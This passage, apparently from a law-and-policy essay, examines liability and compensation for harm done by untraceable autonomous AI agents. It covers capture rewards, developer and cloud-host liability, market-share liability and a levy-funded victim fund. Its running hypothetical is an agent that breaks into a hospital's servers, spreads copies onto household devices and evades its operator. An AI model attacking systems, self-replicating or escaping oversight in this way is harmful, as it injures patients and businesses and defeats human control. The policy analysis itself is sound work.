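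If an untraceable agent sits on a private server that only one company uses, Fagan would generally give ownership to that company, since the agent probably originated there. If it runs on a large cloud service, the first person to gain access to its decrypted code would own it. Amazon would not become the owner just because the agent had rented space on its servers. Anti-hacking laws would have to change to let people claim agents by gaining access to their code.

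Governments or charities could offer bounties for agents that cost more to capture than they are worth. Fagan opposes declaring such agents government property, because the government would still have to catch them and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

The article mainly addresses untaxed income and neglected property, but it also calls for agents to have owners who can bear their liabilities. It does not settle whether a new owner takes on an agent's old debts. Suppose the agent that attacked the hospital has $3 million in a cryptocurrency account. Anyone who captured the agent and inherited its $20 million debt would lose $17 million, so nobody would try. If the captor took the agent free of debt, the $3 million would go to a stranger instead of the victims.

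The new owner should therefore be liable only for what the agent does after its capture, and the money the agent already holds should go to its victims, minus a reward for the captor. Under salvage law, people who rescue a ship similarly earn a reward but do not become its owners. With a 10 per cent reward, the captor would receive $300,000, the hospital $1.62 million and the patients $1.08 million.

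The private-server rule could work badly in the hospital example. The agent took over the hospital's own servers, so the hospital might become the owner of the agent that attacked it. If ownership included the agent's existing debts, the hospital would owe its patients $8 million. Fagan would apply the rule to malicious agents because a server's owner can switch the machine off. That is a good reason to require the owner to do so once they know about the agent, but it doesn't justify making the victim of a break-in pay for the harm. The same reasoning applies to someone whose smart oven is running a copy of the agent.

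### Whether the developer or the computing host should pay

Investigators may be able to identify the model even if they cannot find the operator, for example from files the agent left behind. If developers were strictly liable, the victims would then have someone to sue. The Rhode Island bill might still not help them, because the hospital cannot prove that an unknown user was careful. Making the developer pay first, and recover what it can from the user later, would avoid this problem too.

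The model may also be impossible to identify, or the agent may have used several, as MJ Rathbun did. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from each maker in proportion to its market share. Under this rule, three developers with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market for agents would owe $10 million, $6 million and $4 million in the hospital example. But the pills all had the same formula, whereas one developer's model may be much more likely to break into a hospital than another's.

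A cloud company that hosts an agent can cut it off, but it often does not know what its customers are running. Making the company pay for the harm done by every agent on its servers would be much like making a landlord pay for every tenant's crimes. It would be fairer to hold the host liable if it ignored a credible warning or rented out powerful computers without checking who the customer was. When copies of an agent spread across hijacked household devices, there is no hosting company to warn.

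### How funds pay victims of untraced drivers and oil spills

European Union law requires every member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. Britain has a similar body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau. Every motor insurer must belong to it and pay a levy, which drivers ultimately fund through their premiums. A hit-and-run victim applies to the bureau, which investigates and decides how much to pay. The victim can appeal to an arbitrator. If the driver is found later, the bureau can try to recover the money.

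An international fund set up by a 1992 treaty does something similar for oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea contribute according to the amount they receive, and the fund can collect more after a large spill. Claimants must prove that the oil came from a tanker, but they don't have to identify the tanker. The fund assesses their losses, and they can go to court if they disagree.

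The oil fund and the shipowner's insurance together pay at most about $280 million per spill. If claims exceed that, every claimant receives the same proportion of their loss. The fund can also pursue whoever was responsible. These funds can pay while the culprit is still unknown, unlike industry pools for nuclear accidents, which can pay only once it is known whose reactor failed.

### A fund for the hospital and its patients

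A fund for untraced AI agents could charge developers and cloud companies a levy in proportion to their revenue from AI. It would include cloud companies because a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it, while the companies that host the model earn money from it. Small firms and hobbyists could be exempt, as small oil importers are from the levy that funds oil spill compensation.

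Suppose the fund pays injured people in full and businesses 80 per cent of their losses, so that a hospital still has a reason to protect its servers. For the break-in at one hospital, the patients would receive $8 million and the hospital $9.6 million. If ten such break-ins happened each year and the fund cost $24 million a year to run, it would need $200 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of revenue in an industry that earns $200 billion.

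The fund would need to limit how much it pays out for a disaster. If it capped payments at $10 billion per incident and paid patients first, victims harmed by copies of one agent at 1,000 hospitals would recover half their losses.

| | One hospital | 1,000 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients receive | $8 million of $8 million | $8 billion of $8 billion |
| Hospitals receive | $9.6 million of $12 million | $2 billion of $12 billion |
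| Unpaid | $2.4 million | $10 billion |

The fund could borrow the $10 billion and repay it over ten years, which would add a levy of about 0.5 per cent of revenue, not counting interest on the loan.

The victims would have to prove their losses, show that an AI agent probably caused them, and report the attack so that investigators could look for the owner. It is harder to decide whether they must also prove that no human directed the agent. Shambaugh had the agent's public activity and a statement from its operator, yet he put the chance that it had acted without direction at only 75 per cent. He put the chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human had posed as an AI at 5 per cent.

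Road accident funds compensate victims even when the driver meant to injure them. In 1964, for example, an English court made the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensate a man whom an uninsured driver had injured deliberately. But if the AI fund also covered harm that humans intended, it could pay for a great deal of ordinary cybercrime. If human criminals used AI agents for another 100 break-ins of the same size each year, covering those too would raise the levy from 0.1 to about 1 per cent of revenue.

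A compromise would be to pay injured patients in either case, but pay hospitals only if the agent had probably acted on its own. The levy would then be 0.5 per cent. Hospitals can buy insurance against cybercrime more easily than patients can insure against a hospital's computers failing.

### Weaker deterrence and false claims

A flat levy gives a developer little reason to be careful. The $3 million precaution from the Rhode Island comparison would reduce this fund's average payments by about $3.5 million a year. A developer that paid a tenth of the levy would save only $350,000, so it would not take the precaution. The fund could not easily charge dangerous developers more, because it would often not know whose models had caused the harm. But it could offer a lower rate to companies that kept good logs and checked their customers' identities, which would also make agents easier to trace.

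Operators would have a reason to hide. The logistics firm, for example, could lose its entire $5 million if the hospital found it. Victims who had already been paid would also have less reason to look for the operator. The fund should therefore search for operators itself, take over the victims' claims and keep its files open for years, since evidence can surface as late as it did at Anthropic. If the fund recovered $5 million from the firm, the hospital should receive the first $2.4 million to cover its shortfall, and the fund could keep the other $2.6 million.

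Some claims would be false. A hospital might blame an unknown agent for a failed software update, or a business owner might secretly run the agent that attacked the business. A bounty for capturing agents could also tempt people to release agents just to catch them.

Motor compensation funds have long had to deal with claims that blame invented vehicles. European law lets member states refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle, unless the accident also caused significant injuries. New York's fund requires physical contact with the unidentified vehicle, so a driver who runs off an empty road cannot claim by inventing another car.

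The digital equivalent would be traces of the agent on the victim's own computers. The fund could require an independent investigator to copy the affected servers before the hospital restored them, and could pay only for documented costs. A large hospital could meet those requirements, but a small clinic might have poor logs or have wiped its machines to resume treating patients quickly. The fund should be more lenient with the clinic's injured patients, because they have no control over its records and a doctor can verify their injuries.
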